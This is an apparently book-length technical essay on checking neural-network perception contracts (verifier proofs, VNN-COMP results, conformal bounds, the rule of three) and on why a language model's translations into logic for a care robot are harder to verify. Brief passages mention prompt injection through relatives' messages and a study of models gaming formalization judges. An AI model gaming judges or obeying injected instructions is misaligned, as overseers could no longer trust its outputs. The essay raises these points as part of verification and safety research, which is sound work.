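A contract can also help correct the network's errors during operation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, learn the set of true states that could have produced each output, then make the controller act on the riskiest of them. They tested this on 45 simulated cruise control scenarios in which the original system had been unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. They suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the learned sets did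 not always contain the true state, which means the method still depends on conformance.

Narrowing the contract's range has a similar limitation. If the simplified car's contract covers only daylight, the car is safe only if something prevents it from driving at dusk. A designer could add a `daylight` predicate and let the core drive only when it is true, but the core would then depend on another input component, which would need its own contract.

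## How is a perception contract checked against a neural network?

A perception contract lists the outputs a component may give in each true state of the world. The contract for the simplified car, for example, allows an error of at most 0.3 metres in daylight. To show that a network meets the contract, an engineer needs evidence that its error stays within that limit. The evidence can be a mathematical proof about the network, a contract fitted to the network's measured errors, or a statistical bound on how often the network errs. Each of these leaves something assumed, so choosing among them is largely a matter of choosing which assumption to defend.

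### Proofs about the network

Once trained, a neural network is a fixed formula, so a program called a *neural network verifier* can try to prove facts about it. The verifier takes a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition.

Take a tiny network with one input x, one hidden neuron a = max(0, 2x − 1) and the output z = a − x. An engineer wants to prove that z stays below −0.3 whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6. A verifier could proceed like this:

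1. Bound each part separately. The neuron a lies between 0 and 0.2, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so z lies between −0.6 and −0.2. This proves nothing yet, because −0.2 is above the limit.
2. Split the problem at x = 0.5, where the neuron switches on.
3. Below 0.5, a is 0 and z = −x. Above 0.5, a is 2x − 1 and z = x − 1. In both cases z lies between −0.5 and −0.4, so the property holds.

The bounds in step 1 are quick to compute but loose, because they combine the largest a with the smallest x, which never occur together. Splitting makes them exact, but each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases. Practical verifiers therefore tighten the bounds first and split only when necessary.

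Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
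|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise, over ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Classifier for small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

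VGGNet-16 accounts for only 18 of the problems, and the winner's total does not show how many of those it solved. The team that proposed the transformers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the NNV tool's method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. Li and colleagues judged the perception software in their aircraft-landing study to be well beyond what verifiers could handle.

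A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They list none for the runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool. Rounding is another source of error, since many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact while the deployed network rounds its numbers. The competition's organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

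### Why a robust answer may still be wrong

Most of the image problems in the competition concern *local robustness*, which requires the network to assign the same label to every image that differs from a given image by less than a set amount. If the network labeled a camera image of a resident who has fallen on the floor `asleep(resident)`, a robustness proof for that image would show that the network gives the same wrong label to all nearby images.

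The proof is more useful if someone has labelled the original image correctly, because it then shows that the network is right about every nearby image too, provided such small changes cannot alter the true label. Ladner and colleagues give results for a network trained to make such proofs easier. It labelled 83.54% of 10,000 small test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the correct label robust for 66.04%, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on another 6.58%. A version of the network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57% of the photographs correctly, and the verifier proved the label robust for 35%.

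A camera in use rarely produces an image that close to a labelled one. Even the next frame of the same room may differ by more than 2/255 at many pixels. An engineer could run the verifier on each new frame, but those frames have no labels, so the result would again show only that the network's answer is stable.

### Proofs that start from the state of the world

A perception contract is about the true state, so a proof of conformance has to connect states to images. One method replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates the image. A VNN-COMP problem set uses such a network for an aircraft on a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The generated image is the input to the network that steers. The verifier can treat the two networks as one, with four inputs and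 203,000 parameters, and try to prove that the steering output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. This is close to Hsieh and colleagues' form of contract, which has a centre and a radius for each region of states, but it constrains the steering command instead of the estimated position.

Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce for those inputs. It covers the real camera's images only if the generator can produce all of them, including those with a puddle or a parked truck. Li and colleagues describe a landing study in which Santa Cruz and Shoukry replaced the generator with the geometry of a perspective camera. This approach gave strong guarantees, but it needed expert work for that one application and left out changes in lighting.

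Cheng and colleagues made an early attempt to verify Audi's waypoint network without a model of the camera, using assume-guarantee reasoning. When they allowed every possible image, the verifier always returned counterexamples that no camera would produce, such as images without texture. They therefore verified only the last layers, for activity within the range seen in training. The training images came from one section of the German A9 motorway. In the basic rule, the last layers are M1, the camera and earlier layers are M2, and the limit on the activity is A. Ranges for single neurons were often too loose to prove anything useful, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

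The monitor that checks these ranges cannot detect mistakes by the added network that recognises right-hand bends, because the neurons can stay within their usual ranges even when that network is wrong.

### A contract fitted to data: landing an aircraft

Li and colleagues treated the perception software as a black box and learned its contract from examples. Their simulated aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, 120 metres up, and descends at an angle of 3 degrees. A neural network marks key points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from these points. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abandon the landing.

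They fitted the contract as follows:

1. They set a target: at least 90% of the software's outputs should fall inside the contract. They allowed a gap of 1 percentage point between the measured and the true rate, and a 0.1% chance that the true gap is larger.
2. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to exceed the true average, gave the number of samples: ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500. They used 40,000.
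3. They drew random aircraft states and lighting conditions and recorded the software's estimate for each.
4. They fitted one formula for the typical estimate in each state, and another for a radius around it that captured at least 91% of the samples.
5. They calculated every position the aircraft could reach if the software returned any output inside the contract. If some of these positions were outside the boxes, they split the set of starting positions, removed lighting conditions that caused large errors, and fitted the contract again.

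After 12 rounds, the calculated positions all stayed inside the boxes, and the contract contained 92.4% of the sampled outputs. The remaining lighting conditions formed an irregular set. The rounds had removed most dim and very bright settings, but also a region of nearly normal brightness where glare from the sun hid the key points. Some dim settings remained because sunlight from the same angle made up for the lack of background light. A `daylight` predicate based on a brightness threshold would have been wrong about both the glare region and these dim settings.

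Li and colleagues then simulated new flights, including flights by a racing drone to which they had applied the same method:

| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Measured on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Measured on new flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the permitted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

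With a wider range of starting positions for the aircraft, the algorithm returned a set of positions and lighting conditions as a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from that set failed. This suggests that the method is good at separating safe conditions from dangerous ones.

This check does not prove that the landings are safe, because the theorem that connects the contract to safety requires every output to be inside the contract. The 30 test landings produced about 30,000 outputs, of which 410 were outside, or about 14 per landing. Unless those outputs were concentrated in a few flights, almost every landing violated the assumption at some point, so the bound P(not G) ≤ P(not A) is close to 1. One landing left the region the analysis had calculated, although it stayed inside the boxes. The evidence that the aircraft can tolerate occasional bad estimates comes from the simulations,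 not from the proof.

A smaller problem with the percentages is that Hoeffding's inequality assumes the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn, but the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance. The effect is probably small with 40,000 samples and simple formulas, and the 98.6% comes from new data, but an engineer should not rely on the stated 0.1%.

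### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids this problem by keeping the data for fitting separate from the data for measuring. It also works for a network of any size, because it uses only the outputs. Suppose a camera estimates the gap to the car in front, and an engineer wants an error bound that holds for 90% of new images:

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong an output is, such as the difference in metres between the estimated and true gaps.
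2. Collect new images with known true gaps that nobody used in training the network or choosing the score. These are the calibration images. In this example there are 99.
3. Calculate the 99 scores and sort them from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If it is 2.1 metres, that is the bound.
5. Treat each later estimate as accurate to within 2.1 metres.

The next image's score brings the total to 100. If nothing sets that image apart from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and therefore no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which is the bound.

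The argument works for any network and any pattern of errors, as long as the 100 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Scores from independent images taken in the same conditions are exchangeable.

The condition fails if the engineer calibrates the simplified car in daylight and someone drives it at dusk. The daylight bound might be 0.3 metres, while every error at dusk is 1.2 metres. The bound would then never hold at dusk, and the engineer couldn't tell this from the calculation.

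Including dusk in the calibration data may not help. If 5% of the images come from dusk and have the largest errors, a 90% bound will fail on all of them while still holding for at least 90% of images overall. The guaranteed rate is an average over conditions, so the failures can all occur in the one condition that matters.

### The rule of three

Many input predicates are simply right or wrong, so the engineer counts errors instead of measuring them. A test with no errors still does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which an error-free test would happen only 5% of the time:

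(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Independent trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 30 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

Li and colleagues' 30 safe landings alone are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. The designer with ten predicates and 1,000 decisions would need the last row, because adding up the errors required each predicate to be wrong less than once in ten billion times. At one labelled image per second, three million images would take five weeks and 30 billion about 950 years. One error in the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials with one error give a bound of 1.6% instead of 1%.

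The number of images is often much larger than the number of relevant trials. The cruise-control agent is in danger only if the component supplies `safe` when the gap is unsafe. If 300 error-free test images include only 10 with an unsafe gap, the bound on that error is about 26%. Consecutive video frames can also overstate the number of trials because they may not be independent. A camera that records 30 frames per second collects three million in 28 hours, but if a smear on the lens can affect 100 frames in a row, they may amount to only about 30,000 independent trials, enough to support an error bound of about 1 in 10,000.

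With 999,999 calibration images, conformal prediction lets the engineer take the largest error as the bound, and the next error will exceed it with a probability of at most one in a million, averaged over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. To be 95% confident that the bound from the set actually collected fails at most once in a million times, the engineer still needs three million images, by the same calculation as before.

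### Error bounds for a moving vehicle

A single error bound for all states can be more conservative than necessary. Suppose the camera's estimate of the gap is usually within 10% of the true value, at distances of up to 100 metres. The largest errors are then about 10 metres, so a component that must guarantee a gap of 30 metres can supply `safe` only when the estimate is at least 40 metres. If the engineer instead divides each error by the true gap before sorting the scores, the bound is 10%, and an estimate of 33 metres is enough. The car can then accelerate more often with the same network and images.

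This is the idea behind state-dependent conformal bounds, which *Statistical-Symbolic Verification* (2025) uses to verify systems that rely on perception. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites similar bounds by Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) as a way to include measured uncertainty in the interface between a neural network and symbolic reasoning. An engineer can also divide the states into regions and calibrate each one separately. This prevents good results in one region from hiding bad ones in another, but every region needs its own images.

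Checking is also harder when the vehicle moves, because the network's errors affect where it goes next. The vehicle may drift into states that are rare in the calibration data, and its images are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. Li and colleagues sampled the drone's images along its planned path to keep the two sets of images similar.

A more thorough solution is to treat a whole run as one trial. The engineer records 999 complete runs and scores each by its largest relative error. The next run's error then has at least a 99.9% probability of staying within the largest of those scores throughout. If the core's proof needs only that bound, the guarantee fails in at most 0.1% of runs, however many decisions each run contains.

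However, the calibration runs must come from the system that will operate. If the engineer uses the new bound to change the threshold for `safe`, the car will behave differently and its runs will no longer be exchangeable with the recorded ones. The engineer therefore has to set the threshold first, then check that the measured bound is small enough for it. Changing the network or the controller requires new runs for the same reason.

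### When is the new assumption better than the old one?

The proof of the verified core assumed that the network meets its contract. Each kind of evidence replaces this with a different assumption:

| Evidence | What the engineer now assumes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness proof | Images in use are close to correctly labelled ones | Compare each new image with the stored ones |
| Proof with an image generator | The generator can draw whatever the camera will see | Compare generated images with real ones |
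| Cheng and colleagues' proof | Neurons stay within their recorded ranges, and the added network recognises bends | A monitor for the ranges; only labelled images for the bends |
| Li and colleagues' contract | Real states and lighting resemble the simulated ones, and outputs outside the contract do no harm | Measure the light; conduct real test flights |
| Conformal bound or error-free test | Cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases | Label a sample of the cases that arise in use |

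Replacing one assumption with another helps if the new one is easier to check, especially if the check does not involve the network. In the landing study, the engineer first assumed that the position estimates were accurate, which the aircraft cannot verify without a second source of position. The new assumption has two parts. The first is that the light falls within a known range, which a light sensor could check before the approach begins. The sensor would need a much simpler contract than the network does. The second is that simulated images resemble real ones. This is no easier to check in the air than the original assumption, but engineers can investigate it once on the ground for many flights.

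Replacing one assumption with another achieves little if the new one is just as obscure. When Cheng and colleagues' added network could barely tell whether there was traffic in the next lane, a proof that relied on it would have been almost useless. Deployment in many different places raises a similar problem. Suppose a camera makes no errors about `asleep(resident)` in 3,000 images from 20 flats. If the images are independent, that supports an error rate of at most 0.1% for a random image from those flats. But a customer in another flat needs to know how often the camera fails in a new flat. Only 20 flats have been tested, which supports a failure rate of at most about 14%.

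Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who combines a probabilistic guarantee with other proofs must include the guarantee's assumptions in the combined result. A final report that gives the 0.1% without mentioning the 20 flats makes the original assumption harder to see.

Statistical evidence is weakest against an attacker who chooses the inputs, because the attacker's images are not exchangeable with any test set. A robustness proof still applies, since it covers every change within its limit. But that limit is small, and putting a dummy in the resident's bed changes many pixels by far more than 2/255 of their range.

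## Why is a language model's contract harder to verify?

A camera that watches a resident's bed receives light from the bed. A language model that reads messages about the resident receives whatever somebody chose to write. Suppose the verified core of a care robot contains this plan:

```
new belief unresponsive(resident) : does not believe asleep(resident)
    <- call_for_help
```

The resident's daughter writes, "Mum's fine, just sleeping", and a language model that turns messages into input predicates outputs `asleep(resident)`. An hour later the robot speaks to the resident, gets no answer and adds the belief `unresponsive(resident)`. Because of the `asleep(resident)` predicate, the plan's guard fails and the robot does nothing. That is right if the resident is asleep, but if she has had a stroke, nobody comes, even though the core has followed its plan exactly.

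### Form, faithfulness and truth

A contract for the model could contain three separate promises:

- *Form*: the output is one of the predicates that the core can read.
- *Faithfulness*: the output means what the message means.
- *Truth*: the output matches the resident's actual state.

An output can keep some of these promises and break others:

| Message | Resident | Output | Form | Faithful | True |
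|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mum's fine, just sleeping" | Asleep | "She seems to be asleep." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Mum hasn't slept all day" | Awake | `asleep(resident)` | Yes | No | No |
| "Mum's up and about", sent an hour ago | Now asleep | `asleep(resident)` | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Mum's fine, just sleeping" | Unconscious | `asleep(resident)` | Yes | Yes | No |

To show that the robot helps a resident who needs it, an engineer needs to know that the resident is asleep whenever the model outputs `asleep(resident)`. The converse is not needed, because if the model fails to report a sleeping resident, the only result is an unnecessary call.

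### What software can enforce

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can rule out the tokens that would break a given grammar and then pick from the rest. If the grammar permits only `asleep(resident)`, `awake(resident)` and `unknown(resident)`, every finished output is one of those three.

A formula being syntactically valid is weak evidence that its meaning is correct. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes tests on temporal logic, whose formulas are far more complex than a single predicate. When the grammar was enforced and similar examples were supplied, the share of valid formulas from the small model Mistral-7B rose from 10% to about 93%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7% to 40% at best. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of a system's formulas were valid, but 27.8% had the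 right meaning. About 86% also passed checks that they were neither impossible to satisfy nor trivially true, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong.

Enforcing a grammar can even create errors. If the grammar permitted only `asleep` and `awake`, the model would have to output one of them even for the message "I'm stuck in traffic". Zheng and colleagues therefore want the interface between a neural component and a symbolic one to define, in addition to a format, the meaning of each term, the period for which an output is valid, the evidence behind it and an explicit way to report "unknown".

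*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) presents software for such interfaces, which wraps each call to a language model in a contract. The software checks the output's type, runs conditions a programmer has written and sends any error messages back to the model for another attempt. If every attempt fails, it can return a safe default or the raw output. For the care robot, the raw output would break even the promise about form, and a default is safe only if it isn't `asleep(resident)`.

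### What testing can measure

Researchers need sentences with known correct translations to measure faithfulness. Most of the careful work uses first-order logic, which adds "for every x" and "there is an x" to yes-or-no predicates. An expert writes a reference formula for each sentence, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to it.

Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, split translation into choosing a vocabulary of predicates and writing a formula with it. They tested only the second step, supplying the vocabulary and a description of every symbol. The care robot's designers likewise fix the core's predicates in advance. The test sentences came from a logic course and from FOLIO, a widely used collection of short texts with expert translations into logic.

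The reference formulas contain many errors. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, had two reviewers inspect 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a collection that GPT-4 generated. About 42% of the formulas in each were wrong. Correcting the formulas and vocabularies cut Gemma 4 31B's measured error rate on FOLIO from 49% to 26%. Long sentences are even harder to translate, as Clark and Katz (2026) found in *FOL-Proof* when three small models translated sentences with seven to ten predicates.

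| Test | Model | Correct translations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 logic-course sentences | o3-mini | 94% | Brunello and colleagues, 2025 |
| 159 logic-course sentences | GPT-4o-mini | 84% | Brunello and colleagues, 2025 |
| 1,565 FOLIO sentences | o3-mini | 80% | Brunello and colleagues, 2025 |
| 275 FOLIO entries, corrected | Gemma 4 31B | 74% | Brunello and colleagues, 2026 |
| The unambiguous ones among them | Gemma 4 31B | 83% | Brunello and colleagues, 2026 |
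| 3,000 translations of long sentences | Three small models | 23% | Clark and Katz |

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of the best accuracy now available. The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o-mini scored 73% on one part of FOLIO in the 2025 study and 48% on another part, scored against uncorrected references, in the 2026 study.

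A formula can also have the right logical structure but refer to the wrong thing. *GinSign* (2025) reports that Lang2LTL, a system that translates instructions into temporal logic, got the structure right for every instruction in three test domains. When each proposition also had to refer to the right object or action, Lang2LTL's accuracy fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue, and 39% for a warehouse. The care robot has the same problem with the word "Mum" if its records list two residents with daughters.

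A wrong translation into logic can also score well. *Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) describes one that turned "holding companies hold several companies" into a claim that they hold every company. It scored 0.94 out of 1 on a common metric that compares formulas as graphs. Suo and Emami instead derive statements that a correct translation must imply, and others that it must not, and check both with a theorem prover. On 434 real translations that experts had reviewed, their metric averaged 0.80 for correct ones and 0.20 for those with major errors.

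Using another language model as the judge is cheaper, but its approval may be weak evidence that a formula is correct. On Clark and Katz's long sentences, the best judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only half of the wrong ones. Judges can also miss changes of meaning that a person would notice. In an experiment in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge passed it. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs in the paper's main experiment compiled in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, but the checker has no access to the English text, so compiling doesn't show that a translation is faithful.

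### Why no reader of text can promise truth

Suppose a careful nurse in another town, rather than the model, read the daughter's message. The nurse would also report that the resident is asleep, and would be wrong if the daughter had mistaken unconsciousness for sleep. Even a perfect reader can only report what the author wrote. The message may also have been true when the daughter sent it and false an hour later, just as a car's belief that a gap is safe can go out of date.

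An engineer could treat the daughter and the model as one component, as Hsieh and colleagues did with the camera and its network. The contract would then cover whether the output is true, but the engineer would have to know how often the daughter is mistaken, in a hurry or trying to reassure. If 5% of messages about sleep are false and the model misreads 1%, the output is wrong in at most 6% of cases. A perfect model would lower that limit only to 5%.

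A more accurate output would be `reported_asleep(resident, daughter, 14:05)`, which is true if the model has read the message correctly, so faithfulness is enough. The core then needs a separate rule for when such a report justifies the belief `asleep(resident)`. That rule still contains the assumption about the daughter, but a care manager can now read it, question it and limit it to, say, ten minutes.

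### No formal description of the messages

The model can't control whether its messages are true, so an engineer could at most prove that they are faithful. For that, a neural network verifier would need a formula for the set of all messages reporting that the resident is asleep, and nobody has one. Zheng and colleagues add that even with a specification, verifiers would have severe difficulty scaling to large models.

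Cameras share this obstacle, but two of the ways around it do not work for text. Robustness proofs are useful for images because small changes to pixels rarely alter what an image shows, but changing one word can turn "Mum's fine, just sleeping" into "Mum's fine, not sleeping". Lens geometry can relate the true state to an image, but no such geometry relates the true state to what a daughter writes about her mother.

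Text does have grammar, though, and Clark and Katz use it to check translations without a reference formula:

1. A hand-built grammar of English produces the possible structures of a sentence.
2. Fixed rules turn each structure into a formula, so an ambiguous sentence gives several.
3. A solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them.
4. The program certifies a match, rejects the formula if the search was complete and found none, and otherwise abstains.

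When every premise and question had to pass this check, a reasoning program's answers were all correct on three benchmarks, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions. This check is the closest anyone has come to a proof of faithfulness, though it covers each translation as it arises, not the model as a whole.

The method assumes that people would accept every reading the grammar permits. It certified some sentences of the form "some A is not P" as "no A is P", a reading that English speakers seldom intend. In a care home, "some resident is not asleep" could become "no resident is asleep". The benchmarks use simple, regular English, and the researchers built a set of translation rules for each one. The check matches a predicate to a word mainly by its spelling or dictionary form, so linking "sleeping" to `asleep` would probably need its own rule. The program would mostly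 abstain when relatives write in fragments or another language.

### Predicates without an agreed meaning

A solver can compare two formulas only if their symbols mean the same thing. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that a predicate's name only hints at its meaning, because renaming every symbol leaves the logic unchanged. A faithful translation therefore needs a written meaning for each symbol. They found no work that directly evaluates whether a model has chosen a good vocabulary. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), the propositions came from each request, so there was no shared model of the world in which to test equivalence, and a language model had to judge it instead.

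Doctors can settle whether someone is asleep by measuring brain activity, but it is much less clear what would settle `consents(resident)` or `emergency(resident)`. If a resident says "I suppose so" when a carer offers a bath, two experienced nurses may disagree about whether she has consented, even if they know the same things about her state. An error rate for `consents` then depends on which nurse labelled the test data.

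A care home could define `emergency` as a heart rate below 40 or no response to speech for a minute. This would give the predicate a truth condition and let an engineer measure errors. But the family would still use the word in their own sense, so the problem would move from the model's contract to the requirement. A definition also doesn't resolve ambiguous sentences. "Just sleeping" may describe this moment or how the resident has spent most of the week. Even with a fixed vocabulary, reviewers found more than one defensible translation for 17.8% of the entries in FOLIO and 51% of those in MALLS.

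This obstacle applies equally to a camera that has to report `emergency`. Cameras seem easier to verify partly because designers usually use them to measure distances and positions.

### Authors with an interest in the result

People write messages to a language model for their own purposes, whereas nobody arranges the light at dusk to mislead a car. A son who dreads another night in hospital may write that his mother is asleep when he isn't sure. Even if the model translates his message perfectly, the core will hold a false belief if she is awake. Someone could also word a message to make the model misread it, for example by adding instructions addressed to the model. Tests on ordinary messages don't measure how often such attacks would make the model's translation unfaithful.

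An attacker can also fool a camera, for example with the dummy in the bed, but has to get near it to do so. Anyone with the robot's address can send it a message. This problem is smaller when the robot accepts messages only from known people who would gain nothing from a wrong output. That reduces deliberate deception, but a well-meant message like the daughter's can still mislead the robot.

### Model updates

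If the provider replaces the model, the engineer has to collect the evidence again, as after retraining a camera's network. The robot's engineers usually choose when to retrain that network, but they may not control when another company replaces its model. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning contracts and updating them when the model, its training data or the conditions of use change.

Updates make verification more work, though still possible. The care home can run its labelled messages through each new version with little effort, or keep using an old version if it has its own copy. But if engineers adjust the instructions until the new version passes, those messages are no longer a fair test, and the engineers need new ones.

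### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

The remaining obstacle is that errors repeat. If the model misreads a phrase once, it is likely to misread it again, so ten calls do not provide ten independent opinions. Using several models seems to solve this. Suppose each of them is wrong on 10% of messages. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 0.1%. Now suppose that 2% of messages mislead every model, while the other errors are independent:

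| Number of models | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, 2% shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0004% |

Adding models beyond the third achieves almost nothing. If a predicate is yes-or-no, models that are all wrong must give the same answer, so the robot would have no sign of trouble.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results and 60% in another. More accurate models shared more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a vote among 15 models that was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select that answer.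 *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies when predicting future events, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Unanimous agreement among models is more reliable in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on 6 of 198 hard science questions. Two of the six were not genuine shared errors, which leaves 2%. In one case, all four models made the same assumption about a rotating object and got the same wrong number. Unanimous errors were more common on medical questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that 13% to 22% of unanimous answers on three benchmarks were wrong, and 79% on the hardest set. Instructing the models to argue against their answer changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Giving them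 retrieved evidence against it overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong verdicts and only 3% to 6% of the right ones.

For predicates that require judgement, models can agree with each other more than with people. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) describes three models that classified why school pupils had failed to solve problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the models scored about 0.77 with each other but 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

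Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a public service for checking chatbots against a company's written policies, compares translations more carefully than a vote does. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A language model translates the policy, such as an airline's refund rules, into logical rules and a list of variables with descriptions. Experts can inspect and correct the result.
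2. Three models separately translate a chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion that use those variables.
3. A solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing, even if their wording differs. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises. If it does, the verdict is Valid.

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 examples, three times each, without expert correction of the policies. They report a "soundness" of 99.4%, the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals. But ARc gave only 179 Valid verdicts, and 10 of those (5.6%) were wrong. It approved 14.9% of the answers that deserved approval. An and colleagues report this rate alongside soundness because a system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%.

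Comparing translations from three models reduced errors less than the soundness figure suggests. With a single translation, 27 of 344 approvals were wrong, or 7.8%. Requiring three matching translations almost halved the number of approvals but reduced the share that were wrong by less than a third. One likely reason is that all three translations use the same policy rules, so if those rules contain a mistake, the models can agree on a wrong verdict. In a small study of an airline's policy, expert correction reduced the wrong approvals from 2 out of 13 to none out of 20. Twenty approvals without an error are still consistent with an error rate of about 14%.

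Disagreement between translations is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one translation is wrong or that the text is ambiguous. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a method for legislation in which a solver lists the situations where two formal versions of the same law lead to different decisions, so that a lawyer can examine them. For the care robot, three models would almost certainly agree on `asleep(resident)` and be correct about what the daughter meant. A heart monitor reading would be better evidence of whether the resident is asleep than a fourth model's translation.

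### When a measured error rate is enough

Many engineers would reply that none of this calls for a proof. Hospitals and airlines already rely on people who misread messages, and they manage with training, checks and known error rates. An and colleagues argue similarly that a company running a chatbot wants to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval, and that a refused approval only sends the answer back for revision or to a member of staff. On one set of real policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that ARc approved from 9% to 46%.

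The argument is persuasive for a narrow, fixed task. Suppose the robot reads relatives' messages for a single predicate, `vegetarian_meal(resident)`, with a written definition. The home tests 3,000 typical messages, keeps the same model version and has the kitchen confirm changes with the resident. Nobody gains from a wrong output, mistakes are easy to correct, and an error rate of one in a thousand would be acceptable. A test with no errors would support that rate, and the bound P(not G) ≤ P(not A) would then give a useful guarantee. Because the predicate is supplied, the model also doesn't have to choose its own vocabulary, a step that researchers have not learned to measure.

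`asleep(resident)` meets few of these conditions, because its output can suppress a call for help and its dangerous errors are rare. Suppose one message in a thousand concerns an unconscious resident. A model that translates every message faithfully will score very well on a translation test, even if the families are wrong in all of those cases. To show with 95% confidence that the family and the model together wrongly report sleep for at most 1% of unconscious residents, the home would need 300 such cases without an error, and therefore about 300,000 messages. At 100 messages a day, that would take more than eight years, and the model would probably change several times in that time.

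## What do existing contracts for language-model agents promise?

The care home cannot realistically measure how often `asleep(resident)` is wrong in the cases that matter. Several groups have nevertheless published contracts for agents built on language models. In these agents the model supplies input predicates and also chooses the actions, usually through *tool calls*, which are structured requests such as `refund(order_17, 50)` that ordinary software carries out. The symbolic part of the system mostly checks the actions the model proposes.

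Suppose such an agent manages the evening rounds at the care home. The tool `read_status(resident)` returns the latest entry in the resident's record, and `skip_check(resident)` cancels a nurse's visit. A sensible rule is that the agent may skip a check only if it has read the resident's status and found `asleep`. Now suppose the latest entry is `asleep` because of the daughter's mistaken message, but her mother is unconscious. The agent can follow the rule and still leave her without help, so we can use this case to test whether a contract covers the truth of the agent's beliefs.

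### ContrAgent: rules for a sequence of tool calls

Xiao and colleagues call their system ContrAgent. It treats a run as a list of tool calls and describes the calls with predicates from a fixed vocabulary, for example:

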